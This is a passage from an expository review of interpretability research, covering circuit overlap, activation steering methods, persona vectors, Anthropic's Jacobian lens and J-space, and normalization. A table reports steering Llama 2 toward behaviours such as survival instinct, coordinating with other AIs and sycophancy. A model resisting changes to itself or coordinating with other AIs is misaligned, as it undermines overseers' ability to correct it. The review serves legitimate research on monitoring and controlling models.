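The choice of method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in either. Circuits of heads and layers found with the two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found with one of the methods for two different tasks. A circuit found this way may reflect the attribution method more than the task.

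These results count less directly against the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, because much of the overlap comes from feed-forward layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feed-forward layers. But tasks can share attention heads too. Li and Subramani cite earlier work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit were also used in a task about the colors of objects. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, have overlapping circuits, so overlap by itself is weak evidence that a model solves two tasks in the same way.

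## Steering: adding vectors to the stream

Researchers who trace circuits change a model's activations to learn how it works, but one can also change them to alter what the model writes. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. In the simplest version, the stream x_l at layer l becomes

x_l + c · v

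where v is the steering vector and the number c sets its strength. Most of the research is about where to get v and whether the model will respond to it as intended.

### Gradients and optimized vectors

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters by combining it with a much smaller attribute model, which scores how well a text fits a topic or sentiment. For topics, the attribute model is a list of words. Before choosing each token, the method calculates which change to GPT-2's stored activations would raise the score and moves them slightly in that direction, usually three to ten times. It also keeps the output distribution close to the original model's, because otherwise the text soon becomes unrealistic.

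Human judges rated 11.1% of GPT-2's ordinary samples as on topic, compared with 46.9% of the samples generated after these changes. Generating several ordinary samples and keeping the best one raised the share to only 15.8%. The changes lowered average fluency from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. They also made related words more likely, even ones that weren't on the list.

The activations it changes are the keys and values that attention heads read from earlier tokens. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, instead added a fixed vector to the hidden states of GPT-2 small. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model produce it, with the model's weights frozen. They scored the results with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect match:

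| Where they added the vector | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 |
| Just before the unembedding | 6.7 |

Subramani and colleagues call the last result somewhat surprising, but the unembedding helps explain it. Apart from normalization, a fixed vector added just before the unembedding changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every step, so it can't favor one word first and a different word next. The embedding result shows that having more layers after the added vector isn't enough for steering to work.

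In one experiment, researchers averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and 100 negative ones, and used the difference to change a review's sentiment. When they added the difference in the negative direction to the vector for "the taste is excellent!", strengths of 0.5 and 1 left the sentence unchanged. At 1.5, the model repeated itself about a bitter taste, and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

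Neither method draws on the 2021 framework. The paper on the first method came out two years before the framework and describes a transformer as a process that updates a store of keys and values. The paper on the second came out a few months after the framework but doesn't cite it, and its diagram leaves out residual connections for clarity.

### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found a way to get steering vectors without optimization. Their method, activation addition, has four steps:

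1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and save the stream vectors that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first and multiply the result by a coefficient.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the stream at the first few positions as it enters the same layer, and let the model continue.

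"Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering" took GPT-2 XL's activations for "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the difference to the residual stream before layer 6 (of 48) with a coefficient of 5. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Such examples are the best of three completions, so typical results are less striking.

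Adding the vector at the start of the prompt changes words the model writes later, because attention heads at later positions read the altered keys and values. The method is close to that of Dathathri and colleagues, which also alters keys and values.

For a quantitative test, Turner and colleagues made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank space. Adding it at layer 6, where the effect was strongest, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. The effect declined at later layers. At layer 16, the vector improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings without making other sentences harder to predict. It also had a negligible effect on a test of general knowledge.

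Other effects were smaller. Steering lowered average toxicity scores from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. When the models had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, steering raised the success rate from 41.7% to 66.9% in Llama 3 and from 44.5% to 56.4% in OPT. The paper reports this as the best result to date, but that depends on using Llama 3, the newer model. On OPT, the earlier method PREADD did better, at 62.4%, though its text was far less fluent.

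Turner and colleagues credit Elhage and colleagues with the term "residual stream". They explain their results by hypothesizing that the direction for love versus hate stays about the same across many inputs. This hypothesis concerns different prompts at one layer, so it is separate from the claim that different layers share coordinates.

Early experiments by the same group also bear on whether layers share coordinates. Adding the difference between GPT-2 XL's activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 made its text angrier when the difference was also taken at layer 20. The difference between the two words' embeddings had little or no effect there. A difference taken before layer 2 had an intermediate effect, even when scaled to the length of the layer-20 vector. The layers before layer 20 evidently add something that the steering depends on.

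### Steering individual heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the outputs of selected attention heads to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, which pairs 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions with true and false answers. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true. Many probes did no better than the 50% expected by chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

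They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs at every generated token. If r_h is a head's result and W_O^h its output matrix, a layer's attention step becomes

x_l + Σ_h W_O^h (r_h + α σ_h θ_h)

The direction θ_h points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. The term σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. Heads that aren't selected get no shift.

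Multiplying out the parentheses gives the normal output, W_O^h r_h, plus α σ_h W_O^h θ_h, which is the same on every prompt. Shifting the heads is therefore equivalent to adding one constant vector to the stream at each affected layer. Li and colleagues argue that their method is less intrusive because it leaves irrelevant heads alone. But choosing heads only limits the directions this vector can take, and every later component can still read and respond to it, including heads they didn't select.

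Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. A model can score well on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues' main measure multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. They found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. They emphasize that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller.

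This method is closer to the 2021 framework than activation addition is. Li and colleagues cite the framework for treating each head as adding its own vector to the stream, which lets them probe and shift heads separately.

### Averaging over many pairs

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and a vector made from one pair of prompts includes all of their differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (The published version lists the first author as Rimsky, the name most later papers cite.)

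Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one prompt and "B" in the other, where one letter stands for the behavior of interest and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the stream vectors at the letter:

v = (1/N) Σ [x_l(behavior) − x_l(opposite)]

Suppose a stream's first coordinate encodes the behavior and its second encodes the letter. A pair might give the difference (1, 3) when "A" stands for the behavior and (1, −3) when "B" does. These average to (1, 0), which leaves only the behavior. This works if each letter stands for the behavior about equally often.

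The researchers add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. When a user suggested eating only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added, and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted. They tested seven behaviors, including refusal, and compared steering with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model. The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of choosing the answer that matches the behavior, for six of them:

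| Behavior | Neither | System prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For five of these behaviors, the vector strengthened the effect of the system prompt. For sycophancy, it slightly lowered the score, with or without the prompt. Each behavior had only 50 test questions, so small differences mean little.

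The test questions also had the same format as the questions used to make the vectors, which makes the task easier. Panickssery and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rate free-form answers too, and found that steering also affected these, although large multipliers made the text worse. Finetuning on the sycophancy questions changed the model's multiple-choice answers but not its free-form ones. Steering had little effect on a broad test of knowledge.

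### What happens to an added vector

In the framework's terms, adding a steering vector v with coefficient c is like adding one more component that writes the same thing on every input. Because of additivity, the vector stays in the sum at that position unless something removes it, and because of linear access, every later component can read it. If we ignore normalization, a component that reads with the matrix R gets the same extra input, cRv, whatever the prompt. *VIAS* (2026), which steers models toward several values at once, justifies editing the stream on the grounds that each layer reads from it and writes to it.

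But the picture doesn't tell us what the components will do with the changed input. In the toy model, the stream after the attention head is (1, 2). The feed-forward neuron reads with (0, ½) and writes (−1, 1) if its input is positive, and token A ends up 3 ahead of token B. Suppose we add c times (0, 2) just before the neuron:

| c | Stream before the neuron | Neuron's activation | Final stream | A's lead |
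|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4) | 2 | (−1, 6) | 6 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| −2 | (1, −2) | 0 | (1, −2) | −2 |

While the neuron is active, each step changes A's lead by 3, with 2 coming directly from the vector and 1 from the neuron's response. Once the neuron switches off, each step changes the lead by only 2. The model would still be additive if the neuron instead erased the second coordinate, but both (1, 2) and (1, 4) would then become (1, 0), and adding the vector would have no effect.

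When a steering vector is very long, normalization shrinks everything else in the stream, which is probably part of why large coefficients degrade the text.

Steering therefore depends on later layers responding predictably to the vector, and researchers choose where to add it accordingly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 so that half the network can still act on the vector. Subramani and colleagues found that a vector added near the output can do little more than shift the logits.

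Steering doesn't strictly need any of the four properties. One can add a vector to the hidden state of any network, and researchers did this in 2019 to make LSTM language models reproduce chosen sentences. Shared coordinates matter only when researchers take a vector from one layer and use it at another. Narrow subspaces would help limit side effects, but the method works without them. Steering does need a direction to have much the same effect on different prompts, and none of the four properties guarantees that.

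Optimized steering vectors were developed without the framework, so activation addition presumably could have been too. The framework does explain why the stream is a convenient place to intervene, since a vector added there can reach every later layer, but it doesn't predict which behaviors steering will change.

### Persona vectors and newer uses

Contrastive activation addition still needs suitable questions for each behavior. Chen and colleagues automated this step in 2025 with persona vectors, which represent character traits. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a person writes a definition of the trait, and a language model turns it into pairs of contrasting prompts. Researchers then combine each pair with many questions and average the activation differences at each layer. Five pairs and twenty questions, for example, would give 100 differences per layer. Vectors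 built this way are better suited to free-form text than vectors from multiple-choice answers.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several uses for persona vectors. Subtracting one can suppress a trait, including a trait that finetuning introduced by accident. Researchers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along its vector's direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues had already found that the similarity between their steering vectors and the activation at a token predicted whether the behavior was present there.

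Follow-up work combines persona vectors by adding them. One project extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. But *VIAS* points out that if the vectors for two values lie along the same line, changing their weights can't produce a new direction. For example, if v_2 = 2v_1, then a v_1 + b v_2 is always (a + 2b) v_1, so strengthening one value always affects the other.

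*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers the language a model writes in, to generate text in languages with little training data. It averages the stream over text in the target language and subtracts the average for all the other languages in the study, which removes what the languages have in common. It then scales each vector to length one, so that a given coefficient gives the same amount of steering at every layer. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) had used a similar subtraction, but with the average over a sample of training text, which is useful when a property has no obvious opposite to subtract.

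### How reliable is steering?

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later work dampened the initial optimism about steering. It cites Tan and colleagues (2024) and Da Silva and colleagues (2025), who found that steering's effect can vary substantially between concepts, datasets, prompt templates and layers. A vector can also work less well on prompts that differ from the ones used to make it. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that steering reliably changes several behaviors but can be brittle.

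Averaging the differences between paired prompts can hide disagreement among the pairs. Suppose two pairs of prompts for one behavior give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and two pairs for another give (3, 0) and (−1, 0). Both averages are (1, 0), but in the second case one difference points the opposite way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests whether such patterns predict how well a vector will work. Its measures include how closely individual examples align with the vector and how large the average difference is compared with the variation within each group.

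*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* treats steering failures as a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept along a single direction. The concept may be entangled with others, its direction may rotate with the context, or its representation may be nonlinear. For example, if a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday would point in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector would represent "one day later". Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that handle such cases by moving activations along curved surfaces.

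These explanations are plausible, but a steering failure doesn't establish any of them. The model might represent the concept along a single direction, but later layers might erase the added vector or respond to it only above some threshold, as in the restaurant reviews. Telling these cases apart would require following the vector through the later layers to see which components respond.

Successful steering is good evidence that a direction can influence a behavior, but it doesn't show how the model normally produces that behavior. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector can affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues raised the same concern about patching a single direction.

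Researchers also haven't settled on a way to make the vectors. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses differences between averages but describes the evidence on the best method as mixed. Optimized vectors are more flexible, according to Barez and colleagues, but usually take much more computation.

### Steering compared with prompting

Turner and colleagues argue that one advantage of steering over prompting is that a coefficient can be adjusted continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. They also suggest that steering could combine abilities in ways that no prompt would. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might never write eloquent mathematics when prompted, because it has learned that such text is unlikely, but steering might activate both abilities directly. This is speculation, and they acknowledge that prompting takes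 fewer resources and is more flexible. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

Prompting outperformed all the steering methods on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests steering toward many concepts. The Llama 2 results are more favorable to steering, perhaps because they cover a few behaviors and score the model's choice between two given answers. There, the vector alone beat the system prompt alone on four of the six behaviors, and combining the two worked best for most of the six. It therefore seems reasonable to try prompting first and to use steering for finer control or when instructions alone don't work.

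Prompting may be able to reproduce some of the effects of steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* searches for text that, when added to the end of a prompt, reproduces the activations a steering vector would cause. If the search succeeds, a user who can't edit the stream can get some of the same effect by adding that text to their prompt.

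## The Jacobian lens: which contents of the stream are widely read

A steering vector added to the stream can reach every later layer, but those layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) treat the residual stream as a shared memory and look for the contents that many components use. They studied Anthropic's production models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a new method, the Jacobian lens, which finds directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later in the text.

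### Averaging a derivative

The Jacobian of a calculation is the matrix of its derivatives, which records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Here the input is the stream vector x_{l,t} at layer l and position t. The output is the final stream vector at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

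J_l = average of ∂x_{final,t′} / ∂x_{l,t}

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, applies this matrix to the stream before the usual final steps:

JLens(x_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l x_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which amounts to assuming that later layers pass a change along without responding to it.

In the toy model from the first section, the stream after the attention head is (1, 2), and only the feed-forward neuron remains. While the neuron is active, raising the second coordinate by a small amount d changes the final vector by (0, d) + ½d(−1, 1) = (−½d, 1½d). While it is inactive, the change stays (0, d). If the neuron is active in half of all texts, the average change is (−¼d, 1¼d), and the J-lens turns (1, 2) into (½, 2½). Token A then gets a probability of 92%, compared with 88% from the logit lens and 95% in the final output. The J-lens reflects the later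 layer's average effect, which may differ from its effect on this input.

The product W_U J_l has one row for every token in the vocabulary. These rows are the J-lens vectors, and each is a direction in the stream at layer l. Computing J_l takes a lot of compute, with one backward pass per stream dimension for each batch of text, but ten texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other lenses in the researchers' tests. For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

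The J-lens doesn't need layers to share coordinates, since J_l translates between them. It needs linear access only at the unembedding, and calculating a Jacobian doesn't require additivity. But like steering, it needs a direction to have similar effects in different contexts. It draws on the logit lens and on work by Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged Jacobians to model how a network gets from a subject to a fact about it. Neither depends on the 2021 framework, so the lens probably doesn't either.

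### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions but substantial on four other sets, including rhymes and arithmetic. The tuned lens was the least reliable of the three.

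One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but before 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward, which illustrates its tendency to skip intermediate steps.

The ranking reverses when the goal is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens predicts it best at every layer, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

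The tuned lens skips steps because its training rewards it for doing some of the later layers' computation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, explains that a derivative avoids this because it measures only the effect of having slightly more of a concept. Suppose a later component writes "eight" whenever the amount of "spider" exceeds ½, and that amount is always 0 or 1. A line fitted to these two cases has a slope of 1, so a fitted lens reads "eight" wherever it finds "spider". The derivative is 0 in both cases because a slight change never crosses the threshold.

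Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens. A model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" well before that word is a plausible next token, so the logit lens can miss it.

The comparison also limits the claim that the tuned lens translates between layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's learned matrix was effectively the identity, so it didn't translate coordinates. Nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant that the tuned lens adds.

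### The J-space

A model has more vocabulary tokens, and so more J-lens vectors, than stream dimensions, which means one can usually build any stream vector from J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all sums of positive multiples of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we may use only one at a time. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The vector (3, 1) isn't on any of them, and the nearest point on a ray is (3, 0). So (3, 0) is its J-space part and (0, 1) is the remainder.

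Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. In this example, it contains (3, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum. It also differs from the narrow subspaces discussed earlier, because the J-lens vectors together span most of the stream's dimensions in the middle layers. Only a few of these vectors are strongly active at once, and the active ones change from token to token.

*J-Space* estimates how many J-lens vectors are active by adding them one at a time to a reconstruction of the stream, stopping when the next vector improves it less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information.

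A set of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens readings at any comma included only about six of the words it had read, counting all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the readings included nearly all 80 words on the list once the model had read the first few, even those it hadn't reached. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members at once.

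The J-space has this character only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that range, the lens's readings are mostly noise, and after it they show the next token. Because these boundaries come from the lens itself, the early noise could mean that the lens fails there. To test this without the lens, the researchers replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the stream at that position changed smoothly as they varied the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The stream therefore does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still hold contents that the lens can't read.

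### What the average leaves out

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v of length one is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how much of that effect remains after averaging over later positions and then over different texts. If a push changes the final vector by (0, 1) in one text and (0, −1) in another, the effect has an average size of 1 but averages to zero. The lens then gives zero for that direction, even if the model relies on it heavily.

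None of these factors depends on how much the stream normally varies along v. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and passes on a tenth of any change, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies changes by 5. The lens gives more weight to the second, which holds about 1% of their combined variance, so it's unsurprising that the J-space explains so little of the stream's variance.

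Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to track three independent hidden variables. The lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order, but the researchers didn't test the theory on full-sized language models.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range. The theory suggests that some of this division between the J-space and everything else may come from the lens rather than the model, because averaging over later positions favors information that stays stable, such as a text's topic, over information that changes from word to word.

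### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each of two vectors the stream contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. If the vectors for France and China lay along the first two axes, the swap would change (3, 0, 5) to (0, 3, 5).

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the model's internal "spider" vector for its "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, 70% of swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains some "8".

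They also tested whether the J-space part of a representation matters more than the rest. For this they needed vectors made without the lens. For verbal reports, they averaged the stream before the model's response to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The model then had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. For two-step questions, they used average activations on prompts that implied the same unstated concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each separately:

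| What they swapped | Swapped-in item among the top five outputs | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second. The last row suggests that even the rest of the vector works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

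The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output. The researchers also scaled every change in that test to the same size. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the 59% doesn't measure this part's effect at its natural size. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the swapped concept is never the word the model has to output.

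### Who reads the J-space

If many components read the same representation, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, ordinary swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

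Gurnee and colleagues then looked for evidence of wide reading in the weights. They fed unit-length directions one at a time into the next feed-forward layer and measured the size of the output, relative to the median for random directions. In the middle layers, this gain rose to roughly 10 for J-lens vectors but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write. The researchers call the measure approximate because a feed-forward layer does not normally receive one direction alone.

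A few very responsive neurons could also produce a large gain. To measure breadth, the researchers compared each neuron's read weights with two equal pools of directions, one of J-lens vectors and one of neighboring neurons' weights. The share of neurons whose closest match was a J-lens vector rose from about 15% in early layers to 60–65% in the middle ones (chance is 50%). This is a much smaller effect than the tenfold gain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components read and write J-space patterns as read and write ordinary patterns. The closest measure in the full paper adds up the squared strengths of unusually strong connections, so it reflects both how many there are and how strong they are.

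The theory by Ostrow and colleagues makes the gain less surprising. J-lens vectors tend to point in directions that the later layers amplify, because the Jacobian that defines them includes those layers. The measurements still show that later layers respond far more to some directions than to others.

One experiment tested how these contents reach other positions by measuring how strongly each head's OV circuit passes on J-lens vectors and whether each vector comes out resembling itself rather than another J-lens vector. The top 1% of heads in the middle layers scored well above heads selected in the same way for other sets of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors.

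They then ablated the selected heads. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readings stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

Ablating the selected heads had a much larger effect in a test of injected thoughts. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added a J-lens vector to the stream throughout the user's message, and asked it to report what it detected. With no heads ablated, the model named the injected concept at a rate of 0.54. Ablating the selected heads reduced the rate to 0.09, while ablating random heads didn't lower it. This is good evidence that the selected heads carry J-space contents from the message to the answer. A stricter control would ablate heads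 that copy some other set of directions equally well.

These measurements depend more on the 2021 framework than the lens does. They use linear access to compare a direction with the weights that read it, and the OV circuit to work out what a head copies. Wang's map of composition scores also identified directions that many heads use, but these carry position. So the contents that a model can put into words are not the only ones that are widely read.

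### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues take the term "workspace" from global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's account of the brain. In this theory, specialized systems work mostly in isolation, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. That information can then guide speech and planning, while routine processing goes on without the workspace.

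In one test of this division, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when it had to name a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. The components that continue the text must get the language from somewhere else in the stream, so some tasks don't use the widely read contents.

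The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They see clear parallels in the broad connections and limited capacity, but also several differences. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, whereas J-lens vectors are directions in the same units that carry everything else. In the brain, feedback loops sustain what is in the workspace. Within one forward pass, a transformer can send information only to later layers, at the same or later positions. Something written at layer 60 can't influence layer 40 until the model has produced a token and read it back in.

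Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of ignition, the abrupt, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with mixed country names after the commentary's first draft. Dehaene and Naccache regard the result as a step in that direction, but say it is still unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble the brain's. They note that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, but suspect that many of the vectors represent facets of one idea.

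### Limits of the lens and tests on open models

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" separately, and it shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried building a vector for a whole word from passages in which that word comes next. This handled longer words much better, but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The J-lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so from "spider", "legs" and "eight" we can't tell which belongs to which. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, even in the middle layers.

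The method is fairly easy to try on other models. *JLence* reimplements it on a Mac for four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *J-Space* applies it to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens first showed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia attempted a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts to compute the Jacobians. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but swaps had only a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, while those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. The layers also divided less cleanly than in Claude.

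On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Pairs such as France and Paris may have related vectors, so swapping the country would also swap part of the answer. The three don't report repeating the feed-forward and attention-head measurements, which are the most direct evidence that some contents of the stream are read by many more components than others.

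## Normalization, coordinates and altered residual connections

Most of the methods above simplify the residual stream in some way. They ignore normalization or hold it fixed, treat the choice of coordinates as arbitrary, and assume that every layer adds its output to the same running sum. None of these simplifications holds exactly in trained models, and several large models released in 2026 do not keep a single plain sum.

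### How normalization lets components interfere

Many current models use RMS normalization, which turns a stream vector x with d entries into

norm(x)_i = γ_i x_i / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

The model learns the gains γ_i in training, one per coordinate. Suppose they are all 1 and a component writes (1, 0). If the rest of the stream is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1) and its RMS is 1, so a later component that reads the first coordinate receives 1. If the rest is (0, 7), the sum is (1, 7) and its RMS is √(50/2) = 5, so the same reader receives only 0.2, even though the first coordinate of the sum is still 1. A component can therefore weaken another component's message by writing a lot in a different subspace, even if the virtual weight between it and the reader is zero.

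One way researchers simplify normalization is to fold the gains into the matrix that reads the normalized vector, which leaves only the division. If a component reads with weights (1, 1) and the gains are (2, ½), then reading with weights (2, ½) and no gains gives the same result. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that shared parameters can complicate folding. In GPT-2, for example, the embedding and unembedding use the same matrix, so folding gains into the unembedding requires a separate copy of it.

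Circuit analyses hold the RMS at its recorded value because this makes the read fully linear for that run. With the RMS fixed at 5, (1, 0) and (0, 7), the two parts of (1, 7), contribute (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.4), which add up exactly to the normalized vector. But fixing the RMS can mislead when an intervention is large. If we delete (0, 7), the fixed RMS still gives a first coordinate of 0.2, while the real model would divide (1, 0) by its own RMS of 0.71 and get 1.41.

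Unlike almost all recent models, the original 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, which rescales the running sum itself at every layer. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) say it is unclear whether one can view such a model as refining a prediction layer by layer.

### Growth with depth

The stream's norm grows by about 4.5% per layer on average in GPT-2 XL. Over 48 layers, this multiplies the norm by 1.045^48, or about 8, so an early contribution that no later layer erases ends up with about an eighth of its original share. A steering vector of fixed length likewise has less influence at later layers, leaving aside how those layers respond to it.

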